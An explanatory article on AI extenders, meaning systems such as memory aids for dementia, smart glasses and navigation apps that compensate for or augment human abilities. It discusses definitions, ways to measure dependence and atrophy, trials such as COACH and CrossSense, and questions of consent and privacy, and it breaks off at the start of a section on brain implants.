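# AI extenders: systems that compensate for or augment human abilities, and the risks of dependence and loss of control

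## What is an AI extender, and how does it differ from an ordinary tool?

An AI extender is an artificial intelligence system that interacts closely with a person and regularly compensates for or augments that person's abilities. Compensating means making up for an ability the person has lost or never had, while augmenting means adding to one that is already normal. *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health* (Vold and Hernández-Orallo, 2022) gives the fictional example of Helen, an 80-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. Helen used to rely on physical labels and other cues at home, but now wears augmented reality glasses, which lay text and images over what she sees. The glasses name the objects in front of her, warn her of hazards while she handles things, keep her diary, recognise the faces of family and friends, and guide her when she goes out.

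Clinical technology could not yet do all this when Vold and Hernández-Orallo wrote. They chose the case because it combines a device that a person uses constantly with processing that used to need a human mind, such as recognising a face. People without an impairment can use extenders too. Most people use satellite navigation for comfort or efficiency, so for them the device augments. But unlike the owner of a hammer, both Helen and the healthy driver lose part of what they could do a moment earlier when the device stops.

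### Two definitions

The first formal definition centers on that loss on removal. *AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) starts from the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins's notion of a cognitive artifact, a physical object that people make to aid or improve thinking. It defines a cognitive extender as an external element, physical or virtual, that works in a coupled way with a person and helps them to think. When the extender is removed, "all – or more than – its positive effect is lost". An AI extender is a cognitive extender whose capability comes from AI.

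The word "external" in the definition excludes drugs and other interventions on the brain. The coupling requirement excludes a robot therapist whom a patient sees only occasionally. The loss condition excludes learning, since a person who learns a new word keeps it. It also excludes an augmented reality treatment that cures a phobia, because the effect remains after the patient takes off the headset. The phrase "or more than" covers atrophy, since a person may be worse off after losing the extender than if they had never had it. In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Expand the Human Mind*, the Yale psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger similarly suggests that whether something belongs to human cognition could depend on what happens when someone takes it away.

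*AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) gives a second, shorter and broader definition, in which an extender is a system that regularly augments or compensates the capabilities of another system, such as a human. Its examples are a memory assistant for people with dementia, a brain implant and a smart navigator. It cites the 2019 paper for the concept, but that paper's definition covers only cognition and only things outside the head, which excludes a brain implant that stimulates tissue. Because the 2020 definition covers any capability and sets no condition about location, it would also include a powered exoskeleton that steadies a weak walker. Vold and Hernández-Orallo explicitly exclude exoskeletons and "smart" shoes because these stabilise the body without providing a cognitive function.

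Some devices don't fit neatly inside or outside the narrow boundary. Vold and Hernández-Orallo's own table of clinical uses includes robotic clothing for people with Parkinson's disease, which looks much like an exoskeleton. A brain-computer interface, a device that records brain activity and turns it into commands, text or speech, is also hard to classify. Its electrodes may be inside the skull while its decoder, the program that maps the signals to the intended output, runs on a computer outside it.

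The wider 2020 definition is more useful for studying what happens to the user, because a person whose implant fails faces the same sort of loss as a person whose glasses fail. But it omits removal, which is what makes the category worth having. It is therefore sensible to use the 2020 definition and still ask the 2019 question about removal. Vold and Hernández-Orallo put most weight on a further claim, that an extender is literally part of the user's mind, but Helen loses the same abilities whether or not that is true.

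Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026), in *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems*, object to two assumptions in the 2019 account, that an AI system can extend someone's cognition only if the system is not autonomous and that extension always enhances cognition. The second objection seems right. A person can rely on a system all day and think worse as a result. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), for example, applies the notion of AI extenders to delusions that take shape between a person and a chatbot. The phrase "augments or compensates" in the 2020 definition rests on much the same assumption of benefit. It is better to measure the benefit, which may turn out to be zero or negative.

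### Handing a task over, learning from it, or extending

Hernández-Orallo and Vold use translation to distinguish extension from externalisation and internalisation. Suppose someone has to work in a language they half know. Putting a whole document through a translator and using the output is externalisation, because the system does the entire task separately and the person goes on thinking as before. Internalisation happens when the person studies how the translator deals with an awkward construction and begins to deal with it that way themselves. If this goes far enough, they no longer need the translator for sentences of that kind.

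Extension lies between the two. A person who regularly uses an interactive translator learns how it tends to behave. They give it the easy passages, hold back those they expect it to get wrong, and repair nonsensical sentences. This is a different task from translating by hand, and the person has acquired a new skill, working with this translator, without acquiring the translator's own skill. Hernández-Orallo and Vold compare this with a calculator, whose user needs to master only the buttons.

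They expect the person and the translator together to do much better than either could alone, provided that the person knows a little of the languages. No experiment supported this forecast, and it holds only while the person can catch the translator's mistakes. As translators improve, a half-competent speaker has fewer mistakes to catch. The person may then stop checking, so that extension gradually becomes externalisation without anyone deciding that it should.

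### Coupling and its dimensions

The discussion so far depends on the idea of "coupling", meaning how closely a person and a system work together. The philosopher Richard Heersmink (2014) divides coupling into eight dimensions in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, and Vold and Hernández-Orallo broadly adopt his account.

- Information flow: a map informs its reader and takes nothing back, while a diary returns what its owner put in. With a draft essay, each change prompts the next, so information goes round and round.
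- Reliability: whether the person can get at the information when they need it. A flat battery puts a phone diary out of reach, though a thief who takes a paper diary takes the only copy.
- Durability: a shopping list serves once, an accountant's calculator for a career.
- Trust: whether the person takes the information to be true, with or without stopping to consider it.
- Procedural transparency: how little attention the person needs to operate the thing. A practised abacus user does not think about the beads.
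- Informational transparency: how easily the person understands what they see. Most people can read a photograph, and few can read a brain scan.
- Individualisation: how closely the thing fits one person, and so how hard someone else would find it to use.
- Transformation: how far use changes the person's own ways of thinking.

Heersmink's eight dimensions are all matters of degree, and they describe the relation between a particular person and a particular thing. He does not offer them as necessary and sufficient conditions, and he sets no score above which a tool becomes an extender. So nobody can list which products are extenders. The same navigation app may be an extender for a driver who has used it every working day for six years and an ordinary tool for a tourist who opens it twice.

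### Sorting some familiar cases

With that caution, the two definitions sort familiar cases roughly as follows.

| Case | 2019 definition | 2020 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Paper notebook that its owner consults all day | A cognitive extender, but without AI | Outside, since the scheme classes only AI systems |
| Pocket calculator in daily use | A cognitive extender, but without AI | Outside, for the same reason |
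| Batch translator | No: externalisation | No: a "provider", which waits for requests and answers them |
| Interactive translator in daily use | Yes | Yes, if it regularly adds to what the user can do |
| Route guidance that is always on | Yes, for a driver who relies on it | Yes: a smart navigator is one of the examples |
| Chatbot in use all day | Depends on the use | Nominally a "dialoguer", though the categories overlap |

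Route guidance is the clearest everyday case. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, imagine a taxi driver who always has a navigation app running and does not question it while things seem to go well. She now follows the app instead of street signs. She is very competent at getting around the city with it, but her navigation skills would be negligible without it. She scores high on nearly all of Heersmink's dimensions. The driver is hypothetical and not evidence about real drivers, but the example is plausible. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, observe that people come to experience the suggested route as simply the way to go and stop seeing it as a recommendation from something else.

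A chatbot is harder to classify because one person may use it in all three ways in a single morning. Someone who asks for a finished report and sends it on has externalised the job, while someone who asks for an explanation and then does the next problem alone has internalised something. Someone who spends all day drafting with the chatbot, questioning it, rejecting its suggestions and redrafting, is close to the interactive translator, and the coupling can become very tight. The 2024 paper *Generative midtended cognition* places this kind of joint work closer to social cognition than to the use of a notebook, though it does not treat it as equivalent to social cognition.

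Hernández-Orallo and Vold call the system's lack of autonomy crucial, since otherwise person and system are collaborating and nobody is being extended. That condition was easier to maintain in 2019. A chatbot can now complete a long piece of work by itself and then help its user finish a sentence. Cassinadri and Bianchini drop the ban on autonomy and distinguish relations in which the AI system is constitutive of the user's thinking, complements it or substitutes for it. This fits the chatbot better than a rule that would count it as an extender in one task but not the next. Users seem to recognise their dependence whatever the system is called. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who feel dependent on chatbots describe their own abilities fading. One had noticed it in coding, after spending less time writing code and more time reviewing it. These are self-reports,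 not results from tests of skill.

### What AI adds to a notebook

Philosophers discussed cognitive extension for two decades before anyone wrote about AI extenders, and their stock example was a notebook. In a 1998 thought experiment, Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down a museum's address and looks it up when he wants to go. Helen is in a sense in the same position as Otto, but her equipment is better, and this changes the situation in several ways.

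Otto's notebook contains only what Otto put in it, whereas Helen's glasses can perceive and interpret a scene that she has never described to them. They also decide, at least in a modest sense, which of forty objects on a kitchen counter to label and which movement near the stove to warn her about. A calculator makes no such selection. Its user chooses the sum, and everyone who enters it gets the same answer.

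An AI extender may also build a model of its user. Hernández-Orallo and Vold give the example of a system that learns which word or intonation a person tends to use just before making a compelling argument, then suggests that word to prompt more such arguments. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues think this personalisation distinguishes such systems from older media. A newspaper also shapes what its readers know, but it gives them all the same pages. The researchers also say that the better such a system fits into someone's routine, the harder its influence is to notice.

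Finally, an AI extender changes as it learns from the user, and it may change again when its maker alters the software. Otto, by contrast, can rely on finding the same address in his notebook tomorrow.

The effect on trust is perhaps the most important. Heersmink points out that people trust their own notes without checking because they endorsed the content when they wrote it and believe no one has tampered with it since. Neither reason applies when a name appears beside the face at Helen's door. She has never endorsed that pairing, and her illness may leave her unable to check it. If the name is wrong and nothing warns her, this is a silent error, meaning a wrong output that the user has no sign of and does not notice. A notebook can also be wrong, but its errors are mostly ones its owner wrote.

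Vold and Hernández-Orallo argue that relying on an AI extender is, in some important respects, more like relying on another person than on a static object, because the extender has capacities, such as recognising speech and faces, that only people used to have. Without the glasses, Helen might have asked her daughter who was at the door. The glasses have the advantage of going wherever she goes, but they can also fail in a way that her daughter can't.

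### Measuring benefit, atrophy and dependence

The definitions turn on what a person loses when the extender goes, and three measurements make that exact. Aided performance, A, is how well the person does a task with the extender. Unaided performance, U, is how well a person who has been using the extender does the task without it. Comparison performance, C, is how well similar people who never used the extender do the task at the same time. From these come three differences:

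- benefit = A − C
- atrophy = C − U
- dependence gap = A − U

The dependence gap, A − U, is what the person loses at the moment the extender stops. It equals benefit plus atrophy, (A − C) + (C − U), as long as all three scores are on the same scale.

Benefit and atrophy need to be separated because people can do worse without a tool even if they have lost no skill. Suppose that couriers with route guidance find 90 out of 100 addresses on time, that the same couriers find 50 with the guidance off, and that couriers who never used guidance find 65. The dependence gap is 40, of which 25 is benefit and 15 is atrophy. If the guided couriers had found 65 with the guidance off, the gap would be 25, all of it benefit.

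The 2019 definition can be stated in these terms. If removing the extender takes away all of its positive effect, U falls to C. If removal takes away more than that, U falls below C, and the difference is the atrophy. If U stays above C, the person has learned something and partly internalised the extender. A strict reading of the definition would therefore exclude a translator from which its user picks up even a few phrases. That is surely too narrow, and is another reason to prefer measurement to a yes-or-no test.

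Switching the extender off and testing the same people again reveals the dependence gap, but finding out what the gap consists of requires a comparison group. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that poorer performance after a useful resource is removed is not by itself evidence that using it did damage. They add that testing people before and after use cannot replace a comparison group, because people who never use the system also change through practice, time and experience.

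A before-and-after test can be badly misleading. If Helen does worse without her glasses after two years than she did before she got them, the progression of her Alzheimer's disease may account for the whole decline. Checking this requires a comparison with people at a similar stage who never wore the glasses. The test can also miss harm. A student who uses a chatbot for a year and then scores exactly as before appears unharmed, but if classmates without the chatbot improved by ten points, C − U is ten. "Atrophy" in this sense therefore includes skill that a person never gained as well as skill that they lost. People who choose to use an extender may differ from those who do not, so random assignment is the surest way to make the comparison fair.

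Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues note that evaluations commonly end with the assisted episode, so they measure only A, which can look good for a long time. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) simulates users who gain only a little skill from tasks they do with AI and can lose skill through repeated reliance. Its hypothesis is that such users keep getting acceptable results on routine work while becoming less able to cope when the work gets harder or changes. The simulation's results follow from its assumptions, so they are not evidence that people behave this way, but they do show how a good aided score and a falling unaided one can coexist.

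Looking only at U can be just as misleading. Vold and Hernández-Orallo retell a case from the philosophers Zoe Drayson and Andy Clark about people with Alzheimer's disease living alone in an inner city. They scored so poorly on standard tests that doctors expected to move them into full-time care, yet they continued to cope on their own. When doctors visited their homes, they found open storage cabinets, notes saying what to do and when, and family photographs labeled with names. The tests had measured the patients' unaided memory, but their daily lives depended on how well they managed with these aids, none of which involved AI.

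U depends on when the test takes place, since someone may struggle an hour after losing an extender and manage well a month later. A single score can also hide a change in how people decide. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite medical trainees who worked with a biased AI system and later reproduced its bias when deciding without it, while doing slightly better on the cases that the system had got right.

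### Extenders in AI safety research

The 2020 paper that supplied the wide definition was mainly a survey of what AI safety researchers had been studying. Although the survey is now dated, it helps explain why extenders had received so little attention. A group of researchers from several disciplines proposed lists of distinct kinds of AI system and revised them until they agreed on ten, including "agent", "estimator" (a system that maps an input to a prediction, such as a diagnostic model) and "extender". Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also grouped safety problems into 22 categories. One is dependency, which includes cognitive atrophy and lack of independence.

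They then searched about 111,000 documents from 1970 to 2017 in AI Topics, an archive of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Around 11,000 were research papers, and most of the rest came from the media. By the end of the period, five kinds of system accounted for about 90% of mentions in research: estimators, agents, optimisers, extractors (which search a body of knowledge) and creators. The other five kinds, including extenders, made up the remaining tenth or so. Agents became prominent in AI research in the late 1990s but peaked in safety research only in the early 2000s, and other kinds of system showed a similar lag of about five years.

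The method matched keywords in titles, abstracts and metadata, so it would have missed a paper on navigation aids that used none of the expected words. It also covers only the years up to 2017, well before chatbots became common. The result is still believable as a rough picture of where attention went in that period. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also mention that some accidents with "autopilot" cars may have happened because people mistook an extender for an autonomous agent.

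Safety researchers tend to examine whether a system is robust, whether an operator can interrupt it, and whether it pursues the right goal. With an extender, it is not obvious where the system ends. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, the forerunner of the 2020 survey, lists this difficulty under "social coupling". Even a flawless system can leave someone in danger. Hernández-Orallo and Vold consider the possible arrangements: the system alone, the extended person, the two as a team, the person whom the system has replaced, and the person who has learned its method. They conclude that atrophy endangers the person who has come to need the extender and no longer has it, but makes none of these arrangements unsafe.

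Helen would be in that position if her glasses failed. Vold and Hernández-Orallo describe the glasses as replacing most of the props and aids in her home. A neighbour with the same diagnosis who never had such glasses would still have labels on her cupboards, so Helen could do worse than her neighbour even if the glasses had not harmed her memory at all.

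## How do memory assistants for people with dementia work, and do they help?

The labels on that neighbour's cupboards show what is inside, but they stay the same whatever she is doing. Dementia also makes it hard to do the steps of a familiar task in order, and a label can't show a woman at a washbasin whether she has already used the soap. An assistant that helps with this has to work out what she is doing, how far she has got and whether she needs help.

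*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) describes an early system of this kind and tests it with six people. The technology is old, but later assistants face the same problem. The paper also reports COACH's mistakes in enough detail to show how they affected the users.

### From camera image to prompt

COACH runs in a loop that starts with a video camera on the ceiling above the washbasin. A tracking program picks out the person's hands and the towel by their colour, and can find them again after something has blocked the view. The first version required users to wear a patterned wristband, but this one needs nothing from them, because the designers thought that even pressing a button was too much to expect of people with Alzheimer's disease or overworked carers.

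A second program estimates how far the person has got. It treats handwashing as five essential steps: turning on the water, using soap, rinsing, turning off the water and drying. The camera images are often ambiguous, since someone who touches the tap may or may not have turned it. The program therefore gives a probability to each possible state of affairs and revises these probabilities, known together as the belief state, as new images arrive. The whole model is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing actions when some of the facts are hidden. The general rule for updating in such a model is:

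new probability of state s′ ∝ P(image | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, last action) × old probability of s

The sum runs over every state s that the person could have been in a moment earlier. The program estimates how far the person has probably got, then gives more weight to the states that fit the new image. Suppose it puts the probability that the water is running at 30%, and the next image is four times as likely with the water running as with it off. The odds go from 3:7 to 12:7, and the probability rises to 63%. COACH uses the same approach to estimate how severe the person's dementia is and how responsive they are that day, neither of which any image shows directly.

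The system then decides whether to prompt, which can help a person who is stuck but may interrupt one who is managing. In a simplified model, let p be the probability that the person is stuck, b the benefit of prompting someone who is stuck, and c the harm of interrupting someone who is not. Prompting is worthwhile when pb > (1 − p)c, or equivalently when p > c/(b + c). If b is three times c, the system should prompt as soon as p passes 25%, even though most prompts at that level of confidence will be unnecessary. COACH's own rule also accounts for later steps, and is a lookup table from belief states to actions.

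The same table sets how much help to give. The mildest prompt starts with the person's name, reminds them that they are washing their hands and asks for the next step. A stronger prompt is more concrete, such as "try turning the silver knobs". COACH can then add a video demonstration filmed from the user's point of view, and if that fails it can call a carer. After each prompt, the camera picks up how the person responds and the loop begins again. COACH also carries over its estimate of the person's dementia to the next day.

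### The handwashing trial

The six participants, aged 73 to 92, lived in a long-term care facility in Toronto. Each was to wash their hands once every weekday for eight weeks: ten times without COACH, ten with it, ten without it again and ten with it. In the phases without COACH, a carer hired for the study prompted participants as she normally would. In the other phases, she watched from the hallway and came in only if COACH called her or she saw a need.

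The table gives averages per handwashing. A step counts as completed alone if no human helped, even if COACH did.

| Participant | Steps alone (of 5), without COACH | Steps alone, with COACH | Carer interactions, without COACH | Carer interactions, with COACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 73 | 4.95 | 5.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Woman, 92 | 4.10 | 5.00 | 1.95 | 0.00 |
| Man, 81 | 3.60 | 4.53 | 4.10 | 1.33 |
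| Woman, 87 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Woman, 89 | 4.57 | 5.00 | 2.05 | 1.94 |
| Woman, 88, severe dementia | 0.38 | 1.33 | 15.19 | 15.56 |

Among the five people with moderate dementia, steps completed alone rose from 4.4 to 4.9, and interactions with the carer fell by about 60%. Two of the five had almost no room to improve. The 89-year-old consistently left out the soap and ignored COACH's prompts to use it, though she responded when a human carer asked.

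COACH's prompting was much less accurate than these results suggest. Mihailidis and colleagues judged 78% of its actions correct, but that figure includes 433 occasions when it correctly gave no prompt. Of the 299 prompts it gave, 152 were wrong, and participants ignored 253. Many of the errors occurred because the designers had made the system's confidence that the task was complete fall over time, so that it could recover if it had been mistaken. When people took a long time to dry their hands, it told them to use the soap.

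The correct prompts cannot explain the whole improvement. Over roughly 100 handwashings, people with moderate dementia completed 25 steps in response to correct prompts, or about a quarter of a step each time, while their average rose by nearly half a step. Some of the rest probably came from COACH giving people more time than most carers would, since they sometimes paused for a few seconds and then carried on correctly. With the carer out of the room, nobody could intervene too early. A device that only waited and then called someone might have produced part of the improvement.

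When the researchers withdrew COACH after its first ten trials, the moderate group's average fell from 4.8 steps to 4.5, and it rose to 5.0 when COACH came back. Mihailidis and colleagues take this as a sign that the device, not learning, caused the improvement. But 4.5 is above the group's starting average of 4.3, so people may have learned a little, either from COACH or from using the same washbasin every day. It is impossible to tell without a group who did all 40 trials unaided. There was no sign of atrophy, though two weeks of use is a very short time to look for it.

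### Smart glasses for the whole house

CrossSense, the smart glasses that won the £1 million Longitude Prize on Dementia in March 2026, have to cope with whatever the wearer is doing at home, whereas COACH's designers could assume that the person was washing their hands. Harris (2026) explains in *University of Sussex scientist part of the winning team* that the glasses lay visual cues over the real world, labelling objects and highlighting hazards such as a hot hob. A voice assistant called Wispy uses video and sound to follow what the wearer does, names things and talks the wearer through routines. The makers intend it to adapt to each person as their dementia progresses.

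For Big Issue's *Meet Wispy, the AI assistant helping people with dementia live independently*, a reporter watched Carole Greig, a 71-year-old with dementia who lives alone, make coffee with the glasses on. Wispy reminded her where the milk was and when to switch off the kettle. When she later got up to look out of the window and asked about the weather, Wispy told her the temperature, then mentioned that her coffee and biscuits were waiting. Greig said she often makes a cup and finds it undrunk two hours later. Wispy's loop is much like COACH's, but the user can also start the exchange, which COACH did not allow.

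A system that converses freely can also make a wider range of mistakes than one with a few recorded prompts. Szczepan Orlins, chief executive of CrossSense, told Big Issue that a knowledge graph (a structured store of facts and the relations between them) controls what Wispy can say. Wispy does not make diagnoses or help with driving, and it works only in the home and garden.

Orlins also said that Wispy does not talk about medicines or advise on what someone has taken. But the news site GOOD, citing the company's website, reports that the glasses check in with the wearer about scheduled items, including medications. Both could be true if Wispy mentions that a tablet is due but will not discuss whether the wearer has already taken it. A person with a failing memory would then have to avoid the most dangerous mistake, taking a second dose, without help from Wispy.

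The glasses run for an hour on their own battery, or longer with a portable power bank. According to the Alzheimer's Society, they also need Wi-Fi, so the makers currently design them for use at home.

### A gain that outlasted the glasses

A University of Sussex team tested CrossSense smart glasses with 23 pairs of people with dementia and their carers. Big Issue reports that those with dementia correctly named 46% of household items without the glasses, 82% while wearing them, and 78% an hour after taking them off. The study's recruitment notice, Join Dementia Research's *Could smart-glasses help people living with dementia?* (2025), describes a single visit of up to two hours in the participant's home, with tasks both with and without the glasses.

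Aided performance was therefore 82% and unaided performance after use was 78%, a dependence gap of four points. If people who never wore the glasses would have stayed at 46%, the benefit was 36 points and the atrophy was minus 32, so nearly nine-tenths of the gain remained when the glasses came off. Wearers partly learned this task by using the glasses, which fit the 2019 definition of an extender poorly because removing them lowered performance so little.

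How much participants learned from the glasses is less certain, since practice at the test may explain part of the gain. If the last test used objects that the glasses had already labelled, participants may have remembered words from earlier in the session. That would be useful at home, where people use the same objects every day, but it would not be a general improvement in finding words. An hour is also a short time. Harris mentions improvements in "some users", so some participants may have gained nothing even though the averages improved.

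The makers do want wearers to learn from the glasses. *Dementia smart glasses turn “moonshot” into reality*, from the Longitude Prize on Dementia, describes a training method for learning new associations, which the team hopes will build up reserves in the brain and hold off some symptoms. One of Wispy's prompts, shown over a mug on a table, is a question about what the wearer would like to do with it. This leaves some of the thinking to the wearer, whereas a label would supply the answer. The Sussex test was too short to show whether any of this slows decline.

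It also compared the glasses with no aid at all, which is a weak comparison. A paper sticker on the kettle would presumably help people to name it too. Vold and Hernández-Orallo retell a case from Drayson and Clark in which patients managed to live alone with aids this simple. Such aids have also done well in small trials. The review *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities* reports a study of mouth care in which five people with dementia received pictures to copy, coloured cups, magnifying mirrors and a consistent layout. Four of the five became more independent, and dentists' ratings of their hygiene improved by 47%. The glasses ought to do better than paper when a task has many steps or when things are not in their usual place, so a fair comparison would test them in those situations.

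De Poli, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation by Design*, evaluated the five finalists for the prize's judges, independently of the organisers and the makers. After the award, they said it was still an open question whether people with dementia and their carers can use such products confidently in real life, and whether the benefits last. In other recent research, 14 older adults with memory complaints or cognitive impairment tried smart glasses and were generally positive about them, but this does not show that the glasses help.

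### Reviewing the day with a wearable camera

Research on SenseCam, an older, small wearable camera that takes pictures automatically, gives some reason to think that an aid can help people form lasting memories. In *The use of a wearable camera improves autobiographical memory*, Woodberry, Browne and colleagues used it to record significant events in the lives of six people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. Every two days for two weeks, they tested each person's memory of an event and then went through the pictures with them. They tested recall again after one month and three months, and concluded that the method improved memory for personal events.

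In *SenseCam improves memory for recent events and quality of life*, Browne, Berry and colleagues compared the camera with a written diary in a single patient over up to six months. The patient recalled significantly more detail after reviewing the pictures. A larger randomised trial assigned 51 people with mild Alzheimer's disease to SenseCam, a memory training programme or a diary, with two one-hour sessions a week for six weeks. The SenseCam group had the best memory for personal events both when the training ended and six months later.

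SenseCam used no AI in these studies, and patients did not consult it when they needed to remember something. They rehearsed with its pictures, and the benefit was what they could later recall without it. This makes SenseCam closer to internalisation than to extension. It also suggests that AI glasses could select pictures from the day and go through them with the wearer in the evening, a use the Sussex test did not examine.

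An AI system would need to choose carefully which moments to review. *Towards Augmented Human Memory* (Cinel, Cortis Mack and Ward, 2018) describes an experiment in which people saw objects in different places on a campus tour, then used photographs to practise recalling half of the objects from half of the places. They later remembered more of the objects they had practised. But they remembered fewer of the unpractised objects from those places than of objects from places they had not reviewed at all. An AI system that picked out the highlights of a birthday party might therefore make the rest of the party harder to remember.

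### Living at home for longer

Better naming and recall matter partly because they might let someone go on living at home. ATTILA, a randomised trial in England, tested whether technology helps people do this. Its report, *Assistive technology and telecare to maintain independent living at home*, covers 495 people with dementia, of whom 248 received a full package of assistive technology and telecare and 247, the control group, a limited one. According to *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well‐being*, a professional assessed everyone's needs, but the control group could get only a key safe, a pendant alarm, and a smoke or carbon monoxide alarm without remote monitoring.

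The main measure was the time until a person moved into care. The hazard ratio was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.12) after adjusting for a difference in daily living skills between the groups at the start. People with the full package moved into care at a rate about 16% lower than the controls, but the data are compatible with anything from a 37% reduction to a 12% increase. The full package was also not cost-effective. People who received it had fewer quality-adjusted life years after two years than the controls, based on participants' own ratings of their health.

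ATTILA tested ordinary practice, in which people often received equipment that did not match their assessed needs, and none of that equipment was like CrossSense. The trial could also have missed a modest benefit. Its findings are still a reason for caution about how much a good result on a single task will improve someone's life at home. A person who can name the kettle may still have to move into care because she falls, wanders at night or her husband is exhausted.

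### Prompts that the user cannot check

In the COACH trial, the participant who responded to prompts most often was also the one whom wrong prompts could most easily mislead. This 81-year-old man responded to 34% of the prompts, right or wrong, the highest rate in the group. When he followed a wrong one, he repeated steps, became confused and needed more help than usual from the carer. The 87-year-old woman noticed the errors, and would often ask the machine what she had done and then tell it to shut up.

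Better recognition will reduce such errors, but even a low error rate adds up over a day of prompts, and fewer errors may make people more willing to follow the wrong prompts that remain. An unnoticed error about who is at Helen's door could do much more harm than a prompt to use soap again. Making the system prompt less often would not solve the problem, because when COACH failed to notice a mistake, the person was usually unable to finish the task, even if later prompts were correct.

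A memory assistant can also be wrong about the past. *Cognitive Intervention Targeting Autobiographical Memory Impairment in Patients With Schizophrenia* describes this risk in therapy that uses diaries. The therapist cannot check what the patient wrote, so the sessions may rehearse altered or false memories. A camera largely avoids this risk because its pictures come from the event, but an AI system that describes or summarises the pictures reintroduces it. If Wispy told Greig that her sister had visited on Tuesday when the visitor was a neighbour, Greig might have no memory of the visit to correct the mistake, and going over it again would strengthen the error. CrossSense is open to this risk because its makers want Wispy to encourage reminiscence.

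Keeping the original pictures would let a relative check what the assistant says. But Orlins told Big Issue that CrossSense protects privacy by deleting information that is no longer necessary and by not storing intimate images, which leaves less for anyone to check.

### As the illness advances

The 88-year-old woman with severe dementia declined during the trial. Her score on the Mini-Mental State Examination fell from five to three out of 30. She completed a step in response to five of 33 correct prompts in her first phase with COACH and none of 40 in her second, while her interactions with the carer rose from about 11 to 21 per handwashing. COACH can give more help as a user declines, but its last resort is to call a carer, whom she needed almost all the time by then.

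Rab Nawaz, a neurologist who spoke to GOOD, expects smart glasses to be most useful early on, for cues in the moment. He doubts that they will suit everyone with advanced dementia, or people with paranoia, hallucinations, poor vision or major hearing loss. A voice with no visible speaker could plausibly make things worse for someone who hears voices. Test scores alone also cannot determine who can use such a device. The 81-year-old man had the highest score in the COACH trial but completed fewer steps alone than anyone else with moderate dementia.

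Mihailidis and colleagues suggest starting early, so that the system can learn a person's habits while they still have them. They point out that COACH did no harm to the two most capable participants. This is sensible, but each of those women used COACH only about 20 times. Someone who begins with glasses at the first diagnosis might use them for years and never learn to rely on the notes and fixed places that served Drayson and Clark's patients so well. If she can no longer tolerate the glasses later, it may be too late for her to learn a new system. It would be prudent to keep the paper labels up and to reduce prompts where she can manage without them.

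### Consent when capacity is failing

Relatives or other substitute decision makers gave written consent for all the participants in the COACH trial, but the participants could still express wishes. When COACH prompted the 89-year-old to use soap, she often answered, "No thank you, I don't want to". She had evidently understood the request and was declining it, but the researchers scored this as an ignored prompt, the same as prompts that people had not taken in. An assistant could reasonably accept a refusal to use soap, but it should not accept a refusal to deal with a pan on fire, so its designers have to decide in advance which refusals it will accept.

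People can record their wishes while they still understand what they are agreeing to. Soon after her diagnosis, Helen might have written that she wanted the glasses, that her daughter could receive alerts, and that nobody could watch the recordings. The case for following such instructions is that she will never again be better able to weigh the matter, but when she wrote them she could only guess what would comfort or frighten her later.

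The two sides conflict less if we separate what the device does to Helen now from what others may learn about her. If she keeps pulling the glasses off, the consent she signed earlier is a poor reason to put them back on. But she refused to share the recordings to protect her dignity in just this situation, so a relative should need a serious reason, such as a danger to her, to override that refusal.

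The makers of CrossSense asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, for help with obtaining valid consent and with rules for storing, sharing and deleting data. Their application to an ICO programme, which the regulator has released, says that the system records camera images, voice commands and movement. The ICO's *Current projects* notes that smart glasses can "see" and "hear" everything people do. CrossSense reduces the privacy risk by processing data locally, but the regulator lists software updates, access to performance data and a possible move to cloud processing as remaining challenges. The company has since completed the programme.

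### Monitoring, carers and visitors

Monitoring has advantages for the person as well as the family. A carer who knows the system will call her can leave the bathroom, and Mihailidis and colleagues expect this to give the person more privacy. They also suggest a system that follows someone through daily tasks for months could detect a decline in their abilities. A doctor could then adjust their care sooner.

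But a detailed record of decline can be used against the person it describes. Relatives who read about every unfinished task may conclude that she can no longer live alone, even though she has been coping much as Drayson and Clark's patients did. She may also behave differently if she knows they will read the record.

How much a device records is a poor guide to how much it intrudes. Supersense, another finalist for the Longitude Prize, is a box of sensors with no camera. It tracks daily patterns and sends the family messages such as "Mum's up and the heating came on as usual". CrossSense takes in far more, but it could in principle help its wearer without sending data to anyone. A person might prefer the glasses if she minds her children knowing when she gets up, or the box if she hates cameras. It therefore makes sense to ask about recording and sharing separately, and to let a carer receive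 a call for help without being able to watch what led to it.

Visitors have not agreed to any of this. According to GOOD, the CrossSense glasses can keep track of the wearer's conversations, and so of what other people say to her. Some AI glasses for the general public, such as Meta's Ray-Ban models, have a small light that signals recording. In *AI wearables want to remember everything*, Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the US Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objects that people may not notice the light or know what it means. A notice by the front door would be clearer. A home nurse or a grandchild's friend could also ask Helen to take the glasses off, but she may not know who they are without them.

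## How do brain implants use AI, and how reliable are they?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) uses the brain's electrical activity to estimate what a person is trying to do. When a paralysed person tries to move a hand or say a word, the part of the brain that controls the movement still becomes active. The BCI's software learns which patterns of activity go with which attempts.

Other implants send current into the brain. A conventional deep brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease delivers the same pulses all day, whatever the patient is doing, and needs no AI. Some newer implants also record brain activity. In closed-loop stimulation, the device uses these recordings to adjust the current automatically.

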